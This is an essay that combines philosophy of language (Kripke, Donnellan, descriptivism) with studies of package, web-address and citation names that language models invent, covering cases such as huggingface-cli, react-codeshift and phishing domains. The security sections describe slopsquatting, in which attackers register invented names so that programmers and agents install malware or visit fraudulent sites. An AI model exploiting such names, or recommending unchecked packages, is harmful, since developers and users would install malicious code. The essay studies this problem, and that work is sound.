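# What a language model refers to when it names something that does not exist

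## The problem, and the theories of names it calls on

In 2023, language models kept recommending a software package called "huggingface-cli" to programmers, though no package of that name existed. Language models are programs that write by predicting likely text, including names of software packages, web addresses, papers and product features. Some of these names have no bearer, meaning that there is nothing they belong to, and are called invented names here. Philosophers of language have argued for more than a century about what names without bearers refer to, if anything. In the software case, unlike in most of the older examples, a stranger can later supply the bearer.

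### The huggingface-cli case

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Programmers can fetch files from it with a command-line tool, a program they run by typing its name into a terminal. In late 2023 the tool was named huggingface-cli, but it came in a Python package named huggingface_hub. The documentation of the time, Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*, gave the install command as `pip install -U "huggingface_hub[cli]"`, where pip is the standard installer for Python packages. Models instead produced `pip install huggingface-cli`. That name already belonged to a command, but not to any package. This complicates the case, because the models' output could have been about the command, which was real.

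In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* (March 2024), Bar Lanyado, a researcher at the firm Lasso Security, describes putting tens of thousands of "how to" programming questions to four models and finding huggingface-cli among the package names they invented. He uploaded an empty package under that name, and a dummy under the gibberish name blabladsa123 to gauge how much of the traffic came from automated scanners. In three months, huggingface-cli drew more than 30,000 downloads that Lanyado counts as authentic. A search of GitHub found several large companies that used or recommended the package, and an Alibaba research project's installation instructions included the command to install it. The package's page on the Python Package Index, *HuggingFace integration*, listed a version 0.1 with a 745-byte source file and no description from its author.

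Lanyado gives no upload date. The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024) puts the upload in December 2023 and identifies the Alibaba project as GraphTranslator, whose instructions included the command by February. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) dates the upload to January. Counting back three months from Lanyado's publication on 28 March gives the last week of December, which fits The Register's date slightly better. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports over 15,000 downloads between December and March. Lanyado ran the experiment, so his download figure is the one to use, but he published no count for blabladsa123, so nobody else can redo the subtraction.

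The Register blames the AI's bad advice for thousands of those downloads, but the download count is weaker evidence for that than it seems. A programmer who already used the command huggingface-cli could easily guess, without a model, that the package had the same name, and the DeepLearning.AI item calls the cause of the downloads unclear. Even Willison gets the correct package's name wrong when explaining the mistake, writing "huggingface[cli]" and leaving out half of the name. For the question of reference, it is enough that models repeatedly produced a package name with no bearer, that Lanyado gave it one, and that other people's installers then fetched his package.

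The episode can be divided into three stages. The model writes a name, the name has no bearer for a time, and then someone registers a package under it. The question at the first stage is whether the name refers to anything, and what could make it do so, given that nobody has yet decided to call a package by it.

While no package has the name, people may copy the command into their notes, type it, get an error and ask a colleague about it. Nesbitt, who writes about package registries, points out that the registries' logs of failed requests are in effect a list of missing packages that somebody tried to install. The question here is whether these people refer to anything when they repeat a word that has never had a bearer, and whether repetition alone can give the word a use that others can pick up.

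Whoever registers the name attaches a package to it, despite having had no part in the model's output. Lanyado's upload might have settled what the earlier sentences had been about all along, changed what the name refers to from that day on, or introduced a new name with the same spelling. His upload was a harmless test, but registering names that models invent, so that people who follow the models' advice install the package, is now called "slopsquatting". Seth Larson, who works on security for the Python Software Foundation, suggested the term in a conversation with Nesbitt in April 2025.

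### How the name arises, and what a registry does with it

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model learns these probabilities from a very large body of writing. After "pip install", the likely continuations are package names or strings built like package names, and, as Nesbitt stresses, the model does not look up real packages while it generates text. The package huggingface-cli does not exist, but three sound patterns make its name a very likely continuation. Hugging Face's own documentation repeatedly uses the string as a command, many Python tools use one name for both the package and the command, and a line about installing a tool is where one expects the tool's name.

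That reconstruction is an inference, since nobody has traced the computation inside the models Lanyado used. It is consistent with Churilov (2026), *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, which found that 3.6 to 5.0 percent of the package mentions of five recent models were invented. The paper suggests two causes for the wrong names that models from different companies share. One is documentation that uses a module name or an informal name instead of the package's own. The other is a naming convention applied too broadly. For example, `@ember/service` looks like a package on npm, the JavaScript registry, but the makers of Ember ship that module only inside their main package. Telling a model to admit ignorance does not reliably help, since Lanyado's models invented names even though the prompts told them to say when they did not know the answer.

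A registry is a public database that assigns each identifier to an owner and returns what the owner has placed there. PyPI does this for Python and npm for JavaScript. When someone requests a name, the registry normally returns the package with that name or, if there is none, the error code 404. The exchange contains no information about which package the person meant. `pip install` passes on the name and installs whatever comes back, so a slightly wrong name produces either an error or a different package.

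An unclaimed name generally goes to whoever uploads something under it first. Churilov notes that the uploader needs only an email address and that neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads. But PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names, and on npm the prefix `@ember/` belongs to the Ember organization, so no outsider can take `@ember/service`. The programming language Go has no central registry. Its packages are hosted at web addresses, and Lanyado found that many invented Go packages pointed to domains or user accounts that already had an owner. So whether an invented name can get a bearer, and who can give it one, depends on rules that played no part in producing the name.

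### Two theories of how names refer

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing it is about. "Kyoto" refers to a particular city in Japan, so whether "Kyoto has many temples" is true depends on that city alone. It is harder to explain what makes the name refer to that city. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) sets out two main approaches to this question for names.

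Descriptivism is the view that a name refers to whatever fits the description its users associate with it. In the classical version, which goes back to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, a speaker refers to a thing *x* with the name *N* only if the speaker thinks of *N* as the one and only *F*, for some description *F*, and *x* is in fact the one and only *F*. If nothing fits the description, or several things do, reference fails. The encyclopedia's example is a conversation between people who know two Borises. One says that Boris likes to party, the other asks which Boris, and the description "the former Prime Minister" seems to settle whom the remark was about.

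In his 1970 lectures *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke argued that names do not usually work this way. Most people who have heard of Richard Feynman can say only that he was a physicist or something like that. The description fits thousands of people, yet they still use "Feynman" to refer to Feynman. In other cases the description picks out the wrong person. Many people know only that Kurt Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose that an unknown man, Schmidt, actually wrote the proof and Gödel got hold of the manuscript. Descriptivism would imply that these people have been talking about Schmidt all along, which Kripke denies. He also argues, in a point relevant to invented names, that a name can have a bearer even if everything people believe about that person is true of nobody. Biblical scholars who think that Jonah existed, for example, do not base that view on the story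 of the fish.

Descriptivists have tried to repair the theory. P. F. Strawson let speakers rely on better-informed members of their community for the description. This explains how people who know little about Feynman can still refer to him, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, it means that speakers may no longer know whom they are talking about. Another repair makes "Gödel" mean the man to whom people commonly attribute the proof. Kripke objects that this is circular if everybody does it, because people would be attributing the proof to the man to whom they attribute it, and nothing would have fixed who that is.

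Kripke's own view, which other philosophers developed at about the same time, is the causal-historical theory. On this theory, a name is first given to a thing in an event called a baptism, then passed from speaker to speaker, and it refers to the thing at the start of that chain. For example, parents name a baby, relatives and friends pick up the name and mention her to others, and years later someone who has never met her and knows nothing about her can ask how she is doing. That person borrows the reference from earlier speakers and need not remember who they were.

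A speaker can baptize a thing without seeing it. Kripke discusses Neptune, which the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier may have named before anyone had seen it, as the planet causing certain irregularities in the orbits of other planets. Descriptions therefore still have a role in the causal-historical theory, because they can start a chain even if later speakers do not need them. Le Verrier also proposed a planet called "Vulcan" on similar grounds, but it turned out not to exist.

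Passing on a word is also not enough to pass on its reference. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who has heard of Napoleon and decides to call the hedgehog in the front garden "Napoleon". The speaker got the name from its use for the French general but now intends it to name a hedgehog, so the result is a new name, or at least a new use of the old one. Lanyado did something somewhat similar when he uploaded his package under a word already in circulation. But he was testing who would install the package because of the older use, whereas the hedgehog's owner doesn't expect anyone to mistake it for the general.

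### What a word refers to and what its user has in mind

Both theories mainly aim to explain a name's semantic reference, which is what the name refers to by the rules and history of the language. This can differ from speaker's reference, which is what the person using the name has in mind. In Kripke's example, someone sees Jones at work in a garden, mistakes him for Smith and remarks that Smith is raking the leaves. In one sense the speaker has said something about Jones, the man they saw, but "Smith" has not become a name for Jones. Kripke supports this by pointing out that the speaker would take the remark back on learning who the man was.

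The lecture notes *Kripke on Donnellan* quote Kripke's later, more exact definition of the speaker's referent as the object that the speaker wishes to talk about on a given occasion and believes to meet the conditions for being the semantic referent. This definition fits the case of a programmer who tells a colleague to install huggingface-cli. The programmer wants to talk about Hugging Face's tool and wrongly believes that huggingface-cli is its package name. If told of the mistake, the programmer would probably correct the name and still recommend the tool.

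It is much less obvious that the definition fits the model, because it requires a wish and a belief. Nesbitt raises the same difficulty in discussing security. A developer who types an import statement, the line of code that loads a package, in effect asserts that they know which package they want, but when a model generates the line, "nobody made that assertion". Nesbitt states this without qualification, and philosophers who credit language models with something like beliefs or intentions would dispute it. Because the matter is disputed, we cannot simply apply the case of Smith and Jones to the model.

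An empty name is a name with no bearer. Parents and children use "Santa Claus" without difficulty, as if it referred to someone, but there is no such man. Descriptivists can explain this easily, because they take the name to come with a description (he has a beard and lives at the North Pole) that nobody satisfies. It is harder to explain for those who hold, with John Stuart Mill, that the meaning of a name is simply its bearer. Many causal-historical theorists hold this view, and they seem to have to count "Santa Claus" as a word without a meaning. An invented package name seems to have even less to give it a meaning, since it may appear in only one line of code that a model has just produced, whereas "Santa Claus" has stories, pictures and generations of users behind it.

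### Three answers

The simplest answer is that an invented name refers to nothing. The model used "huggingface-cli" as a package name, but no package had that name, and no baptism had started a chain of uses. It was an empty name like "Santa Claus", but with no stories attached to it.

An opposing view is that the name refers to the real thing the context points to, here the tool inside huggingface_hub. The person asking wanted that tool, the surrounding text was about it, and people had long used the same string as its command. On this view, the model's output referred to the right tool by the wrong name. The view has to account for the fact that names change. The current edition of Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* gives the tool's name as hf, so the string no longer matches even the command that made the error natural.

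The remaining answer is that the name refers to whatever someone has registered under it, which from the winter of 2023–24 was Lanyado's empty package. This answer is appealing because it matches how installers behave. It also avoids the circularity that Kripke found in "the man to whom people attribute the proof", because the registry's record fixes who owns a name regardless of what anyone believes about it. *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama et al., 2025) opens with a comparison that suits this answer, in which a car's navigation system directs a tired driver to an empty field and somebody may have foreseen the mistake. An address can refer to a plot of land before anyone builds on it, but it is doubtful that an unregistered package name refers to anything similar, because PyPI has no reserved place for the name and no record of it.

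Which answer is right affects whether ordinary sentences are true. Suppose a model gives the install command and adds that the package huggingface-cli can download models from Hugging Face. If the name refers to nothing, the sentence is not true, though philosophers disagree over whether it is false or neither true nor false. If the name refers to the real tool, the sentence is true. If it refers to whatever someone has registered under that name, then before Lanyado's upload there was no package for the sentence to describe, truly or falsely. The same sentence produced a day after the upload was false, because his package could not download anything.

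## How often models invent names, and who gives them a bearer

Several research groups have counted the package names that models invent, and others have counted invented web addresses and citations. Few have checked what happens to the names afterwards, although the competing views of what the names refer to depend on it. One view is that an invented name refers to whatever someone has registered under it. If hardly anyone registers these names, that view implies that most of them refer to nothing. It also matters who registers a name, because a product's maker and a thief will attach very different things to it.

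### Invented package names

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2024) tested 16 models on programming questions and collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Some questions came from Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the others from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers took package names from the install commands in the answers, asked each model which packages the task required, and compared the names with complete lists of the packages on PyPI and npm from January 2024. Of 2.23 million package mentions, 19.7 percent named a package that did not exist, using 205,474 different names. The average rate was 5.2 percent for the commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7 percent for the open-source models.

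In April 2026 Churilov put the same questions to five newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2) and collected 199,840 answers. For the fourth version of the paper, in November 2026, he checked the package names against the live registries, using two methods for each registry in two rounds at least twelve hours apart. A name counted as absent only if all the checks agreed. He also looked up when each existing package first appeared, so that a name registered only after the model's answer would not count as real.

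Invented names made up between 3.63 percent (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02 percent (GPT-5.4-mini) of package mentions. The best commercial models had about the same rates in 2024, and DeepSeek's open model, at 4.80 percent, now falls within the range of the other models. Between 2.2 and 3.4 percent of answers contained at least one invented name. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate by mentions but the lowest by answers, mainly because it declined or gave no usable code for 31.5 percent of the questions.

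Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported rates about a quarter higher. The largest error came from treating module names as package names. For example, the package scikit-learn provides a module called sklearn, so a checker that expects every module to share its package's name will wrongly flag a program that loads sklearn.

Other measurements differ much more. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average rate of 24.7 percent for Python across eight models, some of them very small. The figure would have been 32.3 percent if the researchers had included modules that come with Python. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, found a rate near zero on 189 realistic coding tasks after allowing for differing module names. They call the danger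 a "tail-risk problem" that arises mostly in unusual requests.

The choice of questions probably explains part of this spread. In Churilov's data, invented names made up 2.3 to 3.1 percent of mentions when the questions came from Stack Overflow, and 4.8 to 5.4 percent when a model wrote them. Hillah and colleagues used different tasks and models, so their result does not refute Churilov's, but it suggests that programmers making ordinary requests will see invented names less often than his headline rates imply.

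Churilov's study has further limits that push the rates in both directions. The questions have been public since January 2025, so they may have been in the newer models' training data, which would lower the rates. He also missed names in install commands for tools other than pip and npm. However, he still counted some unusual module names as inventions, which raises the rates. He ran GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, and DeepSeek's model name may have pointed to a newer version during the test. None of the five models could search for packages before answering.

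### Why models invent the same names

Many invented names recur, which gives a stronger reason to want a theory of reference for them than if models produced each one only once by chance. When Spracklen and colleagues repeated 500 of the questions ten times each, 43 percent of the invented names came back every time and 39 percent never came back. But 81 percent of the distinct names each appeared in the output of only one of the 16 models.

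Out of 2,282 names, Churilov found 104 that all five of his models invent. Of these, 54 are one edit (a character added, dropped or changed) away from the name of a registered package. Another four begin with an organization's npm prefix, and the remaining 46 fit neither description. In the 2024 study, only 13.4 percent of the invented Python names were within two edits of a real package, so the widely shared names look much more like misspellings than invented names in general do.

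Similar spelling is not enough to show that a model's sentence was about the real package with the nearest name, so anyone who thinks the context supplies the referent needs better evidence. PyPI holds about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million, so many short strings are close to some package by accident. Churilov found that 81 of the 104 names were within two edits of a real package's name, and he dropped that measure because it was not very informative.

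One of the two causes Churilov suggests is informal naming in documentation. Models from different companies learn from many of the same texts, so such naming can lead them to the same wrong name. Even correct code often uses names that differ from package names. For example, 26 names on Churilov's earlier list of shared inventions turned out to be proper module names.

The other suggested cause is an overextended naming convention. In an answer about monitoring software, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 loaded `@opentelemetry/auto`, which does not exist, and on the next line `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`, which does. The OpenTelemetry project has 170 packages under its prefix, and the wrong name looks like one of them. Because the project owns the prefix, no outsider can register the name. *Slopsquatting*, Park's 2025 report for the security company Trend Micro, describes a similar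 tendency to join familiar word parts into plausible library names.

DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini have 344 invented names in common out of 1,005, far more than any other pair. Churilov cannot tell whether the two models learned from the same texts or developed the same habits separately. Nobody has tested either cause by changing what a model learns from.

Spracklen and colleagues also tested whether the invented names were left over from packages deleted from PyPI, and they expected many to be. On the causal-historical theory, such a name could still refer to the deleted package, because it would have had a baptism and a chain of uses that could have reached the model through its training text. But only 133 of the 76,489 invented Python names, or 0.17 percent, matched a package deleted in the preceding years. Nearly all the rest therefore can't refer to a former PyPI package.

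Besides a former package, the bearer may be a package in another registry. Of the invented Python names, 8.7 percent belonged to real JavaScript packages. These names have bearers on npm but not on PyPI, so whether a name counts as invented depends partly on which registry one checks. Nesbitt describes a harder case in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025). Companies keep internal packages in private registries, and a model may have learned their names from leaked code. A check of the public registries would count such a name as invented, even though a company had given a package that name and the model had learned it from there. Nesbitt presents this as a possibility and knows of no attack that used it.

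Models invent names in other parts of software too. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) reports the same pattern for "skills", files of instructions that AI agents load before a task. (An agent is a program in which a model carries out steps itself, such as running commands.) Models from different companies often invent the same skill names, and 15 percent of the distinct names match a package on PyPI or npm. Models can also get only half of a code repository's name wrong. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reports that models gave the wrong owner for 92 percent of recently popular projects.

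### What happened to the package names

On 29 April 2026 Churilov sent the names that all five models invent to PyPI's security team and to the security company Socket, and asked which names an outsider could register. A day later he accidentally put the list in his own public code repository, where it stayed until 7 November. He decided to use the accident to test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them. If it does, the names on the list should have been registered more often than names that had never appeared anywhere.

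Churilov chose the comparison before he checked the registries. He compared the published names with unpublished ones that four of the five models invent, matching the two groups by frequency and length. People had registered none of the 87 published names in this comparison and 2 of the 101 unpublished ones. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from a registration rate 6.9 percentage points lower for published names to one 2.5 points higher.

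This is weak evidence that publication does no harm. If people normally register 1 percent of such names, a comparison of groups this size would reliably detect only a rise to about 10.5 percent or more. The list also attracted little attention, as one archived copy had 20 downloads and one outsider copied the repository. Publication in a widely read article might have a different effect. Churilov himself is the only source for the plan's date.

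Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or 1.1 percent. The median wait before registration was 89 days for the unpublished names among them. One of the 25 packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Another is an empty placeholder that its publisher calls a reservation. A third, under a name that Churilov had printed in his paper, is also empty. He did not inspect the other 22 packages or guess at their owners' intentions.

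When Churilov looked, nobody had supplied a bearer for almost 99 percent of these names. Even if an invented name refers to whatever is in the registry under that name, nearly all of them still referred to nothing, which is also the simplest answer for these names. The registry view and the view that invented names refer to nothing differ only on the remaining 1 percent or so. Those few could still matter a great deal in practice, since a single name, huggingface-cli, drew tens of thousands of downloads.

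Churilov also found at least 23 names that models suggest today and that once belonged to malware the registries have removed. On npm, 13 of the names already had a new bearer when the models produced them, because npm replaces a malicious package with a harmless placeholder. The other ten were on PyPI, where the packages are gone. On the causal-historical theory, what these ten names refer to depends on how the model came to produce them. If it learned the name from reports about the malware, its output may refer to a package that no longer exists. If it put the name together from familiar parts, as the attacker may have done, its use of the name and the attacker's have only the spelling in common. Churilov's data can't show which happened.

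### Web addresses and citations

A web address has an owner, much as a package name does. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes a test in which the company's researchers asked models of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to the sites of 50 brands. The answers contained 131 hostnames under 97 domains. The correct brand owned 64 of the domains, five belonged to unrelated businesses, and 28 were unregistered, parked or without content. The last two groups make up 34 percent of the domains, but Netcraft's opening summary and Security Boulevard's *Report Finds LLMs Are Prone to Be Exploited by Phishing Campaigns* (2025) apply that figure to the hostnames. The figure also overstates the number of invented names, because a parked domain has an owner who is not using it, and Netcraft does not say how many of the 28 had no owner.

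*Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026 by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, covers far more addresses. Two small models from 2025 produced 2.1 million addresses in response to questions about 913 brands, and 37 percent of them did not work. The researchers wrote the questions to provoke mistakes, so the 37 percent figure is not an estimate of what ordinary users see.

In half of the dead addresses, the domain was real and the model had invented a page on it. In another 39.5 percent, it had invented a subdomain, the part in front of a real domain. Only the domain's owner can give such an address a bearer. The remaining 10.8 percent, about 87,600 addresses, had an unregistered domain that anyone could register. Unit 42 also reports some 250,000 domains available for registration, which is hard to reconcile with its own breakdown.

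Citations work differently, because no registry assigns them. Ben Williamson, who edits an education journal, received a manuscript that cited a paper he had never written, "Education governance and datafication". In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026), he recounts searching for the title and finding it again with a different journal and a second author, Nelli Piattoeva, with whom he has written papers. Digital Humanities Now, which featured the post, mentions a growing number of papers that treat the article as a genuine source. The site also carries a summary of *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, which studies this one reference and attributes such citations to predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords.

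A paper that does not exist can appear in a scholarly search engine. Information Matters explains that these systems also collect the references they find inside other papers, so a few citations are enough to create a record. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) documents a Google Scholar entry for a conference paper that its listed authors had not published at that conference, and suggests that scholars copy such entries in good faith. The librarian Aaron Tay points out in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that false references circulated before language models existed, and describes one with 43 citations in Google Scholar.

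The record in Google Scholar looks like a package's page on PyPI, but it may exist merely because somebody mentioned the paper. PyPI lists a package because somebody uploaded something under that name. The paper's name has users, and even an entry in a database, but no bearer. Probably nobody could supply one later either, because a citation normally includes an author, a journal and a year. If Williamson wrote an article under the same title tomorrow, it would still not have appeared in 2022.

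Estimates of how common such citations are should be read with care. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) put the share of fabricated references in 50 surveys of AI research at 17 percent. A second check, using the reference lists in the papers' source files, lowered it to about 0.14 percent. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that confirmed cases at one computing-education conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Even a small share can add up to many cases. Naddaf and Quill's *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, in *Nature*, estimates that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 may contain invalid references generated by AI.

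### The people who supply bearers

Attackers are the best-known group that gives invented names a bearer, and in a few cases their purpose is clear. On 18 February 2026, the models in Unit 42's test produced a web address that appeared to belong to a national postal service. On 10 April, someone registered the domain and used it to offer a malicious Android app in the service's colors. Unit 42's report describes several similar cases.

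It does not show that the attackers got the addresses from a model. In one case, a criminal registered an address resembling a bank's in April 2025, eleven months before Unit 42's models first produced it. A bank's name followed by "business" is an obvious choice for a fraudulent site, even without a model's help. The source matters because an attacker who follows a model's output takes up and exploits an existing use of a name, whereas one who thinks of the same string independently begins a new use.

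Defenders register invented names to keep attackers from taking them, usually with an empty package. The clearest example is react-codeshift, which Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido claimed on npm on 14 January 2026. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen reconstructs the name as a combination of two real tools for rewriting code, jscodeshift and react-codemod. He traces it to a single change on 17 October 2025, when a developer added 47 model-written skills to a public repository. At least two of the skills included instructions for agents to run react-codeshift with npx, which fetches a package from npm and runs it. Other people copied the files, and by January the name appeared in 237 repositories, in one case in a Japanese translation.

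The empty package Eriksen published had about 74 downloads on its first day and between one and four on each of the next five. He attributes the later downloads to agents following the instructions, because an unused package normally gets none after the first day. That is plausible, but the numbers are tiny and he could not see who downloaded the package.

The causal-historical theory traces a name back through a chain of uses, and this chain is unusually well documented. Every copy leads back to one text, written when no package existed and nobody had decided to name one. The skill files even listed paths to files inside the imaginary package. If a chain of uses could create a referent by itself, react-codeshift should have had one before January.

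In July 2025, the same company registered another 14 names that had appeared in documentation although no one had published the packages. Aikido reports real installations of these packages too. Some of the names may not have come from a model, since people also write commands for packages that do not exist.

Product owners can make a model's false statement true by building the feature it describes. Soundslice is a service that turns photographs of sheet music into notation that users can play back. In 2025 its founder, Adrian Holovaty, noticed that people were uploading screenshots of ChatGPT conversations containing ASCII tablature, a way of writing guitar music with ordinary keyboard characters. About five to ten arrived each day for a month or two, according to PC Gamer. ChatGPT had been wrongly telling users that Soundslice could import this notation. Holovaty (2025) writes in *Adding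 a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* that the company considered putting up disclaimers but built the importer instead. He was glad to help people but uneasy about developing features "in response to misinformation".

ChatGPT had described a feature more than named one. Niki's *Gaslight-driven development* reports a second case, which involves an actual identifier. Instant, a company that makes tools for software developers, used the command `tx.update` both to add records and to change them. Models kept writing `tx.create`, and the company eventually added that command too.

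In both cases the owner supplied what the earlier outputs seemed to describe. From then on, descriptivism and the registry answer give the name the same referent, because the thing that bears it also fits the description. They give different answers for Eriksen's placeholder, which can't rewrite any code, and for the malicious postal app. These other cases make it much less convincing that an invented name has a proper bearer before anyone creates one, as the product owners' cases alone might suggest.

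Finally, some bearers come from people who know nothing about the model's output. The five unrelated businesses in Netcraft's test already owned their domains, so those addresses were wrong, not invented. Some of the 22 packages that Churilov did not inspect may belong to programmers who chose an obvious name for their own work. Hillah and colleagues faced the same uncertainty when model-written code led them to two recently registered PyPI packages with very little information about their authors. They flagged both for review but stressed that both might well be legitimate projects at an early stage. If so, their makers named them in the ordinary way, and it would be odd to say that this settled what a model was talking about.

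## The view that an invented name refers to nothing

The simplest view is that an invented name refers to nothing until someone registers it. The argument for this view has to come from an account of how names refer. A name's absence from a registry does not prove it, because many words refer to things that no registry lists.

### No baptism and no chain

On this view, a speaker can refer to a thing by name only if somebody gave it that name and the speaker either is that person or got the name from them, directly or through others. Nobody has given an invented name to anything, so it is an empty name, and repeating it does not make it refer to anything.

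This is the causal-historical theory applied to a new case. In a baptism, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the person who does the naming either perceives the thing or describes it. The name react-codeshift did not get a bearer in either way. Eriksen traced it to skill files that a model wrote in October 2025, when nobody could have perceived a package of that name because there was none. The files described what the package supposedly did, but nobody had decided that the name should belong to whatever fitted the description. The developers who copied the files borrowed a name from a text that had no reference to lend. (The name huggingface-cli is a messier example, because a chain does lead from it back to a real command.)

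Sainsbury (2014), in *The Same Name*, does not accept the first premise. He argues that history determines which name a person is using, but that what the name refers to depends on what the members of a community have settled on using it for. The conclusion still follows, because before January 2026 the people copying react-codeshift did not regularly use the name for any package, and so had not settled on anything for it to refer to.

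The standard example of a name that failed to refer to anything is "Vulcan", the name of a supposed planet closer to the Sun than Mercury. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Everyone Went on a Wild Goose Chase Looking for the Planet*, Le Verrier published a paper in 1859 suggesting that such a planet existed, which would have explained irregularities in Mercury's orbit. In the same year Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor and amateur astronomer, reported a small object crossing the face of the Sun, and Le Verrier calculated an orbit from the report. According to MacTutor, a website on the history of mathematics, astronomers looked for the planet for more than half a century, especially during solar eclipses. The planet did not exist, and Einstein's general theory of relativity eventually explained Mercury's orbit without it.

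The name "Vulcan" referred to nothing, even though it had almost everything a name could need in order to refer. A competent astronomer meant it to name a planet and described that planet precisely, someone thought he had seen it, and a whole profession used the word. If all that was not enough, it is hard to see how a name in a line of generated code could refer to anything.

Kollerstrom (2009), in *The Naming of Neptune*, finds that Le Verrier chose the planet's name right after hearing that his prediction was correct. Neptune is therefore a poor example of something named before anyone had seen it, although philosophers often pair it with Vulcan as if Le Verrier had named two unseen planets and only one turned out to exist. The philosophical point that a thing can be named before anyone sees it does not depend on this example.

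Donnellan (1974), in *Speaking of nothing*, traces the history that explains why a person uses a name. That history leads back to the name's bearer if it has one, and otherwise to an event that rules a bearer out, which he calls a "block". A child's use of "Santa Claus" goes back to stories that adults told as if they were true, and the use of "Vulcan" goes back to a hypothesis that nothing satisfied. Donnellan's rule is that "N does not exist" is true exactly when the history of N ends in a block. In the case of react-codeshift, the block is a text from October 2025. We know its date and location, which we don't know for the origins of most myths.

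In *Vacuous Names and Fictional Entities*, a 1973 lecture, Kripke rejects the view that "Vulcan does not exist" simply means that the chain behind the name leads nowhere. Moses might have existed even if nobody had ever called him "Moses", so a statement about his existence cannot just be a statement about a name. The objection does not apply to Donnellan's rule if the rule only specifies when the denial is true, not what it means.

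Kripke also thinks that a sentence such as "Vulcan is smaller than Mercury" expresses no proposition, because nobody can specify the circumstances in which it would have been true. The emptiness view does not need this extra claim, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Schwarz, in the blog post *Kripke on empty names*, points out that "I've had breakfast on Vulcan today" seems plainly false. And someone who does not yet know whether Vulcan exists can sensibly say that, if Le Verrier is right, astronomers will eventually observe it. A programmer can just as sensibly say that if the model is right, react-codeshift will be on npm, and a careful programmer ought to think this before looking. Savage, in *Four Problems with Empty Names*, makes the underlying point that the Greeks who worshipped Zeus were wrong about the world, not about the meanings of their words.

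### When something later fits the description

A descriptivist can accept all this about Vulcan and still think that "react-codeshift" might refer to something. *Descriptive names* are names that somebody introduces with a description, and *‘Neptune’ between ‘Hesperus’ and ‘Vulcan’* (2005) defends the view that such names for hypothesised objects are themselves descriptions. A sentence containing "Vulcan" would then be about whatever planet fits the hypothesis, if any does. By the same reasoning, "react-codeshift" would stand for something like "the package that rewrites React code as the skill files explain". Nothing fitted that description in October 2025, but software, unlike a planet, is something people can make. If somebody wrote a suitable package, perhaps the files would turn out to have been about it.

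Kripke's argument about unicorns contradicts this. He held that even if biologists discovered horse-like animals with a single horn that fitted everything in the myth, this alone would not show that unicorns had existed. The storytellers might never have had contact with these animals, in which case the match would be a coincidence. To find out that unicorns were real, one would have to discover that the stories came from the animals.

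Kripke makes the same point about Sherlock Holmes, whose stories could be true of a real man without being about him. Suppose a real detective, unknown to Arthur Conan Doyle, happened to do everything Holmes does in the stories. If the detective sued for invasion of privacy and the judge accepted that the resemblance was an accident, he would lose. (Kripke later heard that English libel law might be more favorable to the detective.)

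The reason is that the stories contain too little detail to identify a species. "Unicorn" was supposed to name a species, and members of a species share an internal structure that the myth never describes. Kripke imagines "fool's unicorns", which look like the unicorns in the myth but belong to some other species. Two quite different species could fit the stories equally well, and there would be no fact about which were the unicorns.

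Suppose that a programmer who has never seen the skill files writes a tool for updating React code that does everything the files described, and publishes it as react-codeshift, a fairly obvious name. On Kripke's reasoning, the files were still not about this tool, because another programmer could have written a different tool with the same abilities, and the files would have fitted that one just as well.

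Kripke allows an exception, which is more interesting for software than for animals. If a story completely specified a species' biology, including its internal structure and ancestry, it might arguably be about a real species that matched, even by coincidence. Myths never do this, but a model can write out an entire program. If somebody independently published the same program, character for character, the exception might apply, though I doubt that it would make the model's name refer to the published program.

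A package remains the same package when its maintainers change its code from version to version, so it is not identical with any particular code. A perfect match would show that the model had described one version of the code. Most invented names come with no code, only an install command.

It is no coincidence that the Soundslice importer and Instant's `tx.create` match what models had written, since their makers built them because of it. But Kripke requires the stories to come from the animals, and the models described these features before they existed. If a laboratory bred a horned horse tomorrow to match the medieval bestiaries, the monks who wrote them would still not have been describing that animal. Holovaty's importer likewise made ChatGPT's advice correct from then on, but the earlier advice had not been about that importer.

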